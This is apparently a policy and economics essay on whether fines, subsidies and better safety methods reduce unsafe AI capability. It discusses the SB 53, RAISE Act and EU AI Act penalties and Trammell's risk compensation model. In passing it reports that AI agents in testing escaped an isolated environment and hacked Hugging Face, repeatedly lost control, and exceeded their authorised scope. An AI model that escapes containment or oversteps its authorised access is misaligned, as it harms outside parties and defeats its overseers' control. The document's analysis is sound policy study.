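If we treat turnover as the developer's budget in the running example, a fine of 3, imposed with certainty, could enforce a limit of about 38 unsafe units but not a limit of 20. The American fines are far smaller. A million dollars is about 0.01 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, and a fine of that proportion could only bring the developer down from 50 units to just over 49. Its income effect would also be negligible. The income effect would be noticeable if the fines were large, because nothing in the three penalty provisions returns the money to developers.

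If a court treated each unsafe release as a separate violation, California's penalty would rise with the number of such releases and look more like a charge per unit. However, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and penalises them if they break it, but doesn't set a safety standard for releases. The framework must cover certain subjects, but the developer chooses most of its content and may change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore reduce its exposure by promising less, so the penalty raises the cost of unsafe capability only to the extent that the developer's promises are strict.

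Earlier versions of these laws were closer to a textbook penalty on unsafe deployment. The bill that New York's legislature passed would have barred companies from releasing frontier models that could create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The current penalty section doesn't list unsafe release among the violations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 notes a similar reduction from $10 million.

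California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, went furthest. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes its penalties as up to 10 percent of compute cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that used $1 billion of compute, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. Since stronger models generally take more compute, these penalties would have risen with capability. If they had raised the price of every unit of unsafe capability by 10 or 30 percent, the developer in the running example would have cut unsafe capability from 50 to 45.5 or 38.5, at an elasticity of 1.

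### Detection and enforcement

A developer that doubts it will have to pay a penalty should multiply the penalty by the chance of paying it. For a developer that cares only about its average outcome, a one-in-four chance of paying raises the fine needed to enforce the 20-unit limit from 20 to 80. If the chance is below one in five, even a fine equal to its whole budget would be too small. A fine of 3 could enforce a limit of about 38 units if it were certain, but only a looser limit of about 46 if the chance of paying were one in ten.

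In Europe, the chance that a developer will have to pay a fine is hard to judge because enforcement has only just begun. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of them about the safety and security of models (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). On 24 November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was still gathering information from developers about safety incidents. Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's response. The EU's Court of Justice can then reduce or cancel the fine.

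The evidence also comes largely from the companies themselves. An open letter that Uuk summarises points out that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the AI Office's anonymous channel for whistleblowers. Insiders are probably best placed to notice a violation that leaves no trace outside the company.

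The expected penalty also depends on regulators' willingness to impose fines. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. If developers expect such threats to deter regulators, the expected penalty falls even if the law doesn't change.

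Fines may not be the EU's main enforcement tool, though. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security, expects orders to correct violations to outnumber major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. An order that takes a model off the market limits unsafe deployment directly, because the developer cannot pay a fine and carry on. Like a fine, it works only on violations that the authorities discover.

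### Building what cannot be released

A developer that can't release an unsafe model may still build it and use it internally. Suppose the developer releases 25 of its original 50 units of unsafe capability and uses the other 25 itself, and the penalty doubles the price of released units only. The developer still spends 50 on safe capability and 50 on the two unsafe uses together.

| Elasticity between released and internal use | Released unsafe capability | Internal unsafe capability | Total unsafe capability |
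|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 14.6 | 20.7 | 35.4 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 41.7 |

A penalty on all unsafe capability would have lowered the total to 25. The penalty on release lowers it by less in every case, and if the developer can readily use its models internally instead, internal use grows by a third. The low elasticity describes a company that builds models mainly to sell them and has less reason to build what it can't sell. The high elasticity describes a company that can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

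Internal use can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 didn't cover the attack, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Most incidents developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

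California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but deliberately leaves them out of models it is training or testing. If that is right, much of the company's unsafe capability is in models that a penalty on deployment doesn't reach. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards.

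California is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalty would total $200,000, but it might count many more violations.

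The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. This demand could matter more, because the amount would rise with the company's gain. But taking away the gain deters a developer only if it is sure to be caught. If it is caught only half the time, breaking the rule is still profitable on average. And violations during development are hard to catch. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the attorney general's claim that the company hasn't answered detailed questions about such incidents.

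Existing AI laws cover some internal use. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the catastrophic risks of using its models internally, and the developer must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. New York will require similar summaries every three months, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A developer that violates its framework through internal use can therefore face the same $1 million penalty as one that violates it in a release.

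The EU's rules apply to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, according to European Commission guidance. Uuk reports that the Commission has nevertheless asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and how they have changed their practices in response.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation. This would make violations inside a laboratory easier to detect, but it would add little to the expected cost of committing them because the maximum penalty would still be $1 million.

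## Does the answer change for a firm that can raise more money?

Yes, because a firm that maximises profit and can raise money freely has no income effect. A safety grant smaller than its existing safety spending therefore doesn't change what it builds. A price subsidy for safe capability can still raise unsafe capability, but only if more of one kind makes the other more profitable. In that case, a penalty on unsafe capability also lowers safe capability, and the two effects are equally large. Anthropic's finances in late 2026 look closer to this model than to a fixed budget, but neither it nor its rivals can buy chips and electricity as quickly as they can raise cash.

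### A firm that already has the money it needs

A developer that can borrow or sell shares at a steady cost expands safe and unsafe capability until the last unit of each brings in only what it costs. A cash gift doesn't change the revenue or cost of another unit, so the developer builds what it would have built anyway and its shareholders keep the gift.

For example, let the developer's revenue be

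10S + 10U − S² − U² + bSU

and let each unit of either kind cost 2. The squared terms make each extra unit worth less than the one before. The number b measures how much one kind of capability adds to the return on the other. (It has to lie between −2 and 2, or the firm would expand without limit or build only one kind.) With a subsidy of s on each safe unit and a penalty of t on each unsafe unit, profit is highest when

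2S − bU = 8 + s

2U − bS = 8 − t

| | Safe capability | Unsafe capability | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, no policy | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| b = 1, subsidy of 1 | 8.67 | 8.33 | 72.3 |
| b = 1, penalty of 1 | 7.67 | 7.33 | 56.3 |
| b = −1, no policy | 2.67 | 2.67 | 21.3 |
| b = −1, subsidy of 1 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 24.3 |
| b = −1, penalty of 1 | 3 | 2 | 19 |

At b = 1, the subsidy raises unsafe capability by 1/3 and the penalty lowers safe capability by 1/3. At b = −1, both signs reverse. At b = 0, the subsidy raises safe capability from 4 to 4.5 and leaves unsafe capability at 4.

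At b = 1, an earmarked grant of 10 raises the firm's profit to 74 but changes nothing else, because the firm was already spending 16 on safe capability. The fixed-budget developer would have put half of a grant that size into unsafe capability. A grant of 18 is more than the firm was already spending, and it pays for 9 safe units. These make unsafe capability more profitable, so the firm raises that too, from 8 to 8.5.

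Grants also no longer undermine fines. At b = 1, a limit of 6 unsafe units reduces the firm's profit by 3, so a fine of 3 is enough to enforce the limit. A grant that doesn't bind adds the same amount to profit whether or not the firm complies, so a fine of 3 is still enough.

### Why the two effects are equal

Let π be the firm's highest possible profit. If the subsidy rises by a very small amount, the firm collects that amount on each of its S safe units. Changing its plans adds almost nothing further, because they were already the most profitable ones available. So profit rises at the rate S as the subsidy rises, and by the same reasoning it falls at the rate U as the penalty rises:

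∂π/∂s = S and ∂π/∂t = −U

Now differentiate the first equation with respect to t and the second with respect to s. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the results are the same number:

∂S/∂t = −∂U/∂s

Each unit of subsidy on safe capability therefore raises unsafe capability by as much as each unit of penalty on unsafe capability lowers safe capability. The first step is known as Hotelling's lemma. Bröcker and Requate (2022) use it in *Substitution and size effect for factor demand revisited* to study how a firm's purchases respond to prices. They show that with two inputs, the sign of the cross effect depends only on whether more of one input raises or lowers the return on the other.

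If a subsidy leads a firm that can raise more money to increase both safe and unsafe capability, a penalty can't lead it to increase safe capability. A developer with a fixed budget can respond in both ways if unsafe capability is a luxury. Anyone who believes in that asymmetry therefore needs a reason to think that money is scarce for the developer. A weaker claim about shares can still hold. At b = 1, the penalty lowers both kinds of capability but raises the safe share from 50 to 51.1 percent.

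Subsidies can still raise unsafe capability without an income effect, because cheaper inputs make it profitable for the firm to expand. Bröcker and Requate call this the size effect. At b = 1, a subsidised firm that kept its revenue at the original 96 would cut unsafe capability from 8 to about 7.8. But expanding is more profitable, and it raises unsafe capability to 8.33. Bröcker and Requate likewise conclude that subsidising clean inputs can increase the use of polluting ones, and that taxing polluting inputs doesn't necessarily increase the use of clean ones.

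The sign of b for a frontier developer probably depends on whether it sells its models or uses them for internal research. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) argues that several models can do most enterprise work equally well, so customers choose the cheapest. If customers also treat safe and unsafe versions as interchangeable, each version takes sales from the other and b is negative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core plan as using AI to improve AI. If the internal models that do this work fail the safety standard, they still make the next safe product better, so b is positive.

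### Entry and exit

Subsidies and penalties can also change the number of developers. In the example with b = −1, a newcomer with startup costs of 23 would enter only with the subsidy, because profit is 24.3 with it and 21.3 without it. A firm with fixed costs of 20 would leave under the penalty.

Suppose there are seven such firms, with 18.7 units of unsafe capability between them. The subsidy lowers the total to 16.3. One new firm would bring it back to 18.7, and a second would take it to 21, assuming newcomers don't take sales from existing firms. A subsidy can therefore make every developer less unsafe and still increase unsafe capability overall.

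This argument comes from the economics of pollution. Cropper and Oates (1992), in *Environmental Economics*, explain that a subsidy for cutting sulfur emissions gives a factory the same incentive to cut them as an equal tax would, but the subsidy raises profits and attracts firms, while the tax drives firms out. To get the right number of firms, a government has to make each one pay for the damage from all its emissions, not only from the last unit.

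Baumol and Oates (1988), in *Taxes versus subsidies*, compare a polluter asking for financial help to a robber asking his victims to fund his reform. Kohn, in *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*, credits them with first recognising that a subsidy can lower each firm's emissions but raise the industry's. In Kohn's simplest case, emissions per unit of output are constant, so firms can pollute less only by producing less. Subsidised firms cut output but make a profit, so new firms enter until the profit disappears. The product ends up cheaper than before, customers buy more of it, and total emissions rise.

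The result can fail if firms pollute less per unit of output as they shrink, if they can install cleaner technology, or if new entrants drive up the cost of scarce managers. Conrad and Wang (1993), in *The effect of emission taxes and abatement subsidies on market structure*, compare competitive markets, markets with a few large firms, and markets with one dominant firm. They find that taxes and subsidies have opposite effects on market structure but move the industry's emissions in a similar direction. A government should therefore check whether the perverse case is likely rather than assume it will happen.

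A safety subsidy would probably attract few new companies to frontier AI. Paying for half of the compute that Anthropic seems to use for safety research would cut its total compute bill by about 2 percent, and a newcomer would still have to raise the money for the other 98 percent. Entry is easier for small companies that adapt someone else's model, so a subsidy that covered their testing costs could have a larger effect there.

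In the economic model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), compute subsidies always raise the profits of the company that supplies the underlying AI model, but they can lower the profits of the firms that adapt it, which end up processing more data and paying the supplier more each time they run the AI model.

Governments can limit the entry effect by restricting who gets the subsidy. Cropper and Oates describe a scheme by the economist Gene Mumy that taxes emissions above a baseline and subsidises reductions below it. New firms get a baseline of zero, so they can't collect the subsidy. Existing firms keep their right to it even if they close, so it gives them no reason to stay open. An AI version would need a baseline for each developer's unsafe capability, which is much harder to measure than sulfur emissions.

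Penalties have the opposite problem. In Tsoy's model, an overly strict safety requirement can make the AI supplier leave the market, or make its customers stop using the AI. This lowers safe capability even if the firms that remain become safer.

### Can developers raise the money?

Anthropic had raised $141 billion by its stock-market filing in October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. A $50 million safety grant would add about 0.04 percent to that remaining sum. CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* (2026) reports that the flotation could raise as much as another $100 billion. It's hard to see how an ordinary grant could pay for a training run that a company in this position would otherwise have had to cancel.

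OpenAI is in a weaker financial position. It raised $122 billion in March, but when it sought another $30 billion in the autumn, weak demand led it to lower the target to $20 billion and its valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. CzechCrunch reports that it raised less than half of the original $30 billion. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary that relies on Wall Street Journal reporting, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below the company's outlook for the quarter.

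OpenAI's budget still isn't fixed, because it could probably raise more by accepting a lower valuation, but each extra dollar now costs it more. A grant to such a company partly replaces its most expensive funding and partly lets it build more, so some of the income effect returns. The effect would be tiny for a grant in the millions and noticeable for one in the billions.

Anthropic's position could also change, and after a sharp fall in demand the fixed-budget model might describe the company quite well. Reuters estimated from an earlier confidential prospectus that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, with about 80 percent payable whether or not it uses the capacity. MarketWatch's later figure of up to $807 billion includes spending that may never happen, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing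 Commitments Through 2045*. Customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic itself warns that slow growth could strain its cash and increase the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

### Can money buy chips, power and people?

Anthropic already has more customer demand than its compute can serve, and it can't fix that immediately with cash. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects are running late. Supplying one gigawatt would take 33 to 50 such sites. International Business Times' *Electricity is Emerging as the Next Constraint on America's AI Race* (2026) describes how the energy system moves more slowly than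 AI development.

Hardware suppliers are short of capacity too. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that demand for AMD's AI systems exceeds supply, that the memory maker Micron has already contracted more than 75 percent of its fiscal 2027 deliveries, and that some customers of the optical component maker Coherent are reserving capacity for 2028.

But the shortage doesn't keep a developer's compute fixed for long. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting all of it by December. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third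 quarter. Spending that quadruples each year doubles every six months, although some of the increase may reflect higher prices. It is therefore reasonable to assume a fixed stock of compute over a few months, but not over two years.

When chips are scarce, a developer that gets more of them may leave fewer for others. *Subsidies to Industry and the Environment* makes a similar point about pollution. If an economy is already using all its resources, a subsidy's effect on emissions depends partly on how dirty the subsidised industry is compared with the industry that would otherwise have used those resources. If a safety subsidy helps a careful laboratory outbid a careless one for chips, total unsafe capability could fall even if the careful laboratory's own unsafe capability rises.

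There is less evidence on research staff. CzechCrunch reports that OpenAI's share-based pay reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A shortage of good researchers could explain this, but so could a larger workforce. If experienced safety researchers are scarce, a subsidy that many laboratories claim at once will partly go into higher salaries. It will then fund less safety work than its size suggests, and any side effect on unsafe capability will also be smaller.

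### Plenty of cash, too few chips

A developer with spare cash and a fixed stock of compute behaves differently from the developers in both earlier models. Suppose each unit of capability, safe or unsafe, takes one unit of compute. At b = 1, the firm in the example would like 16 units of compute but has only 12, so it builds 6 safe and 6 unsafe units. A subsidy of 1 moves it to 6.17 safe and 5.83 unsafe units, and a penalty of 1 has the same effect. Neither policy can change the total, so the firm responds only to the gap between the returns on safe and unsafe capability. With b = −1 and 4 units of compute, either policy moves it from 2 units of each to 2.5 safe and 1.5 unsafe.

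A subsidy for safe capability therefore can't raise unsafe capability while compute is fixed, whatever the sign of b. At b = 1, the subsidy starts to raise unsafe capability once the firm can get all the chips it wants. Evaluators could therefore find a fall in unsafe capability after three months and a rise after two years.

The form of a grant also matters more. A cash grant changes nothing, since the firm isn't short of cash. But if a government gives it 3 units of computing time for safety work, the firm uses them for safe capability, moves 1.5 of its own units to unsafe capability, and ends up with 7.5 of each. Computing credits therefore have the income effect that cash no longer has. A funder that wants to help a developer short of chips should avoid giving it chips unless the funder can make sure that the developer doesn't cut its own safety compute.

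## Can better safety methods lead one developer to take more risk?

Better safety methods can lead a developer to take more risk if safety concerns are keeping it far below the capability it would otherwise build. A better method makes each increase in capability less dangerous, but the developer may respond by increasing capability so much that overall risk rises, an effect called risk compensation. The pauses and withheld releases of 2026 show that AI companies do sometimes hold back, but probably not by enough for most safety work to increase overall risk.

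*Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) recounts the best-known example, Sam Peltzman's 1975 conclusion that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no compensation, but Trammell, an economist, doesn't think they rule it out, because drivers would surely take more care if seat belts were banned and steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests. He gives reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a possible AI example. It makes models more reliable, so it may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable ones.

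### Trading survival for capability

In Trammell's model, a laboratory deploys an AI system that either causes an existential catastrophe immediately or is safe. People outside the laboratory first do an amount S of safety work. (In this model S stands for safety work, not safe capability.) The laboratory then chooses its capability C to maximise

P × (C + k)

P is the probability of survival. C is the AI's capability, measured by its value to the laboratory, so one more unit is any improvement or wider deployment that the laboratory values at 1. At C = 0, the laboratory has the most capable AI that carries no risk. The constant k is the value of life without risky AI. The laboratory values the outcome at C + k if everyone survives and at 0 if there is a catastrophe.

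Trammell's main formula for survival is

P = e^(−C/S)

More capability lowers survival, and more safety work raises it if capability stays the same. The laboratory stops adding capability when the value of a little more just balances the extra chance of losing everything:

e^(−C/S) − (1/S) × e^(−C/S) × (C + k) = 0

This simplifies to C + k = S, so the laboratory chooses C = S − k. If S is below k, it builds nothing risky. Otherwise the probability of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)), which falls as S rises if k is positive.

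With k = 1, the numbers work out as follows. The last two columns add a limit of 3 on useful capability.

| Safety work | Capability, no limit | Survival | Capability, limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

When safety work doubles from 2 to 4, the laboratory also doubles C + k from 2 to 4. Because k is fixed at 1, capability C triples from 1 to 3. Risk depends on the ratio of capability to safety work, which rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

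If k is 0, capability doubles when safety work doubles, and the probability of survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. If k is negative, the laboratory thinks life without AI is worse than the catastrophe, so it takes terrible risks at first. Safety work then raises the probability of survival. Trammell considers a positive k more typical.

Aviation helps explain this result. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for people to fly regularly, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash. The table with a limit has the same U shape.

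The order of moves also matters. If the laboratory fixed its capability first and outsiders then added safety work, the chance of survival would rise. Trammell instead has the laboratory choose its capability last. He also leaves out the laboratory's own safety spending, to separate risk compensation from crowding out, in which outside safety work replaces the laboratory's own.

In this model, more safety work makes the laboratory better off even as the chance of survival falls. The laboratory's expected value rises from 1 at S = 1 to 1.9 at S = 4. People who value life without AI more highly may be worse off. For someone who sets k at 5 but values capability as the laboratory does, the expected value of the laboratory's choices falls from 5 to 3.8. With no limit on capability, that value doesn't return to 5 until S reaches about 8.

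### Carrots and potatoes

Trammell explains the result with the example of a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. A government wants people to eat more carrots, so it pays for a farming method that grows 1.2 carrots on the land that used to grow one. Carrots become cheaper. If the shopper thinks the two vegetables are nearly interchangeable, she buys fewer potatoes. If she wants a fixed ratio of them in her stew, she buys more of both.

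When safety work doubles, the laboratory can have twice as much capability at the same probability of survival, so each unit of capability now reduces that probability by half as much. But safety work can't raise the laboratory's maximum probability of survival, which is already 1 if it gives up all risky capability.

The laboratory's response depends on the elasticity of substitution, as it did in the fixed-budget model. When k is 0, the elasticity between capability and survival is 1, and a cut in the price of capability leaves survival unchanged. When k is positive, the elasticity is above 1, and the same cut leads the laboratory to give up some survival. A positive k makes survival worth having even without capability, but it also means the laboratory starts with little or no risky capability and has plenty of room to add more.

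This reverses the conclusion from the fixed-budget model, where an elasticity above 1 meant that a subsidy for safe capability lowered unsafe capability. That subsidy reduced the price of the safe product, whereas safety work in Trammell's model lets the laboratory build more of the dangerous product for the same risk.

### Safety work that makes survival cheaper

Some safety work instead reduces how much capability a developer must give up to be safer. Trammell recommends work that makes a medium-capability system much safer to deploy without doing the same for a stronger system that the laboratory was holding back because it seemed too dangerous.

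Suppose a laboratory with k = 1 can deploy a medium system worth 1 or a strong system worth 3. The chance of survival is 0.9 with the medium system and 0.4 with the strong one. The medium system gives an expected value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the strong one gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the laboratory deploys the medium system. If researchers raise the medium system's survival chance to 0.95, the laboratory still deploys it and everyone is safer. If they instead raise the strong system's survival chance to 0.5, its expected value becomes 2.0, so the laboratory switches to it and the chance of survival drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

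Fixing the network isolation around a coding agent already on sale probably belongs with the first kind of work. A general method for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors looks more like the second, although it may still be the more important research. In favour of the general method, Trammell notes that companies already work hard on systems they are about to release, so outside work on those systems is more likely to replace work the companies would have done themselves.

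Research that measures danger doesn't count as safety work in the model, because it doesn't make added capability less risky. If an evaluation shows that a system is riskier than its developer thought, the developer may respond by building less. Trammell also suggests combining safety work with a legal cap on capability. In the example with k = 1, a cap of 1 would keep survival at 0.78 when S is 4, instead of 0.47 without the cap.

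A penalty on capability also helps, but less reliably than a cap. If a government took half the value of every unit of risky capability, the laboratory would choose C = S − 2k. At S = 4 and k = 1, it would build 2 units instead of 3, and survival would be 0.61. If k were 0, the penalty would change nothing, because halving the value of every choice leaves their ranking the same.

### How far below its limit is the developer?

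The model's most extreme results hold only if capability is valuable without limit. Trammell thinks this is unrealistic, since more capability eventually costs more than it brings in. But a sudden limit, like the 3 in the table, is also unrealistic, because it implies that safety work is more than fully offset up to the limit and not offset at all beyond it.

In a smoother version of the model, each extra unit of capability is worth a little less than the one before. Suppose the value of surviving with capability c is 1 + c − c²/12, so the laboratory would stop at c = 6 even if there were no danger. The probability of survival is still e^(−c/S).

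| Safety work | Capability | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 3.4 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 4.6 | 0.75 |

Survival is lowest when the laboratory builds 2 units, a third of what it would build if it didn't worry about safety. Above 2 units, safety work still leads it to build more, but not by enough to cancel the benefit. Other values for k and for the limit move this turning point, but as long as k is positive, it comes before the laboratory reaches half of its unrestrained level. So in this version, safety work can backfire only if safety concerns have cut capability by more than half.

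This fits Trammell's explanation for why compensation seems to be strong in NASCAR motor racing. Driving slightly faster can make a driver much more likely to win, so racers give up a lot by holding back for safety, whereas airline pilots would gain very little by flying recklessly. Trammell also compares heroin with alcohol, which causes more deaths. He thinks that if heroin became just as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does.

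The result also depends on the survival formula. In the comments, Trammell considers P = 1 − C²/S, where the first small increases in capability carry almost no danger. With k = 1, survival falls from 0.89 to 0.81 as S rises from 1 to 4, so safety work still lowers survival, but by much less.

He also says that his results hold for P = S ÷ (C + S). Under this formula, more safety work does allow more capability at the same risk, but his other results don't follow. Once S is above k, the laboratory always gains from more capability, so it goes straight to the limit if there is one. With k = 1 and a limit of 3, the chance of survival drops from 1 to about 0.25 as soon as S passes 1, because the laboratory then starts building capability. Further safety work only raises it, to 0.4 at S = 2 and 0.57 at S = 4.

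Nobody knows which formula describes advanced AI. I would therefore put little weight on the exact numbers and more on the role of restraint.

### Mistaken beliefs and slow responses

A laboratory may also be wrong about how safe it is. The next table shows the true probability of survival under different beliefs, still with k = 1 and no limit on capability.

| Safety work | Accurate belief | Thinks there is twice as much safety work | Thinks the benefit grows with S² | Thinks the benefit grows with √S |
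|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.15 | Almost 0 | 0.80 |

A laboratory that always believes there is twice as much safety work as there is runs far higher risks, but it responds to additional safety work much as an accurate one does. The response is much worse when the laboratory overestimates what each addition achieves. If it underestimates this, the chance of survival falls less and eventually recovers. Trammell therefore prefers safety work that developers think is less effective than it is. A commenter adds that when people greatly overestimate how much a project has reduced risk, it is worth telling them so.

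Another commenter doubts that laboratories and safety researchers have very different goals, and thinks they mainly disagree about facts. Trammell expects their values to differ somewhat too, for example because some people care mostly about the next few decades and others care about the distant future. He accepts that disagreement about facts could matter more.

Safety work has a temporary benefit if the laboratory takes time to expand capability in response. Suppose safety work rises from 2 to 4 while capability stays at 1. The probability of survival rises from 0.61 to 0.78, then falls to 0.47 once the laboratory has expanded. A study that ended before the expansion would show only the improvement. Trammell suggests that this may be one reason studies of other safety measures find so little risk compensation.

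The delay between an improvement in AI safety and the extra risk a developer takes could be long or short. A laboratory that needs a larger training run to use its new safety margin may have to wait for chips. But a laboratory that is holding back a stronger model it has already trained can release it as soon as the safety fix works.

### Are developers holding back?

One commenter on Trammell's post argues that risk compensation may not apply to AI because developers show no "meaningful restraint". If they are already building as much as they can, better safety methods can't lead them to build more, so extra risk-taking won't offset the benefits of safety work. The commenter also thinks that much technical safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer will continue when the others have stopped.

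Trammell largely agrees about the present, and says he doesn't know whether the effect is large for AI. But he expects developers to show more restraint in the future. If a system offered enormous benefits but also a large chance of disaster, a developer might hold back far more than it did in 2024, and safety work could then undo more of that restraint.

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some work in 2026. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which ended on 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

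These events weaken the claim that developers never restrain themselves, but they also show how safety work could end that restraint. After OpenAI paused training again in September, the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Research that supplied those safeguards sooner would therefore also lead OpenAI to resume training sooner.

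However, in the smoother version of the model, safety work backfires only when the developer is building less than half of what it otherwise would, and a two-week pause is only about 4 percent of a year. The comparison is rough, because time lost isn't the same as capability forgone. The shelved release is closer to what Trammell has in mind, but OpenAI was still offering GPT-6 Astra, and it's hard to say how much more the newer model would have been worth. The companies may also have stopped partly to protect their reputations after the summer's hacking incidents, in which case better safety methods would have less effect on when they resumed.

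Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats progress in safety and restraint on capability as separate contributors to security. He works at Anthropic, but the views are his own. Risk compensation occurs when progress in safety reduces restraint, so a funder that wants both may have to support restraint directly.

### A developer with a limit on what it will give up

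In a June 2026 post from Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris offers a more hopeful model, in which a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. People who want more safety can try to raise that limit or find measures that provide more safety for the same sacrifice.

For example, suppose a company will accept a slowdown of up to 10 percent. A monitor slows the company by 4 percent and cuts risk by 40 percent. Better isolation adds a 5 percent slowdown and extra testing adds 6 percent, and each cuts the remaining risk by 30 percent. The company can adopt the monitor and the isolation, which leave 42 percent of the original risk. If researchers halve the slowdown from every measure, the company can adopt all three with a total slowdown of 7.5 percent, leaving 29 percent of the original risk.

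Risk falls here because the company's limit stays the same when safety gets cheaper. Shlegeris thinks such a limit could come from negotiation with employees who might otherwise quit. These employees can choose the measures that give the most safety for the cost, and they are well placed to check whether the company adopts them.

His other case is a developer that shares the concerns of safety advocates but has to hurry because of a less careful competitor. This developer weighs safety against usefulness freely, so risk compensation is possible. But one of Shlegeris's definitions of usefulness is the probability that other people cause no catastrophe. If better safety methods lead the developer to accept more risk from its own AI in order to reduce the risk from everyone else's, someone who shares its values and beliefs should welcome the change. (How the competitor responds is a separate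 problem.)

The effect of a better safety method depends on the rule the developer follows. With a fixed limit on cost, the method lowers risk. With a fixed limit on risk, the developer adds capability until risk is back at the limit. If the developer trades survival against capability as in Trammell's main example, risk can rise.

OpenAI's promise to resume training once it is confident in its safeguards sounds most like a fixed limit on risk. Under that rule, safety research mainly lets the company move sooner. This is harmless if the company judges the risk correctly, but dangerous if it overestimates its safeguards. Shlegeris doubts that governments will set a numerical limit like this, because he expects AI companies to impose risks so high that regulators would find any realistic figure unacceptable.

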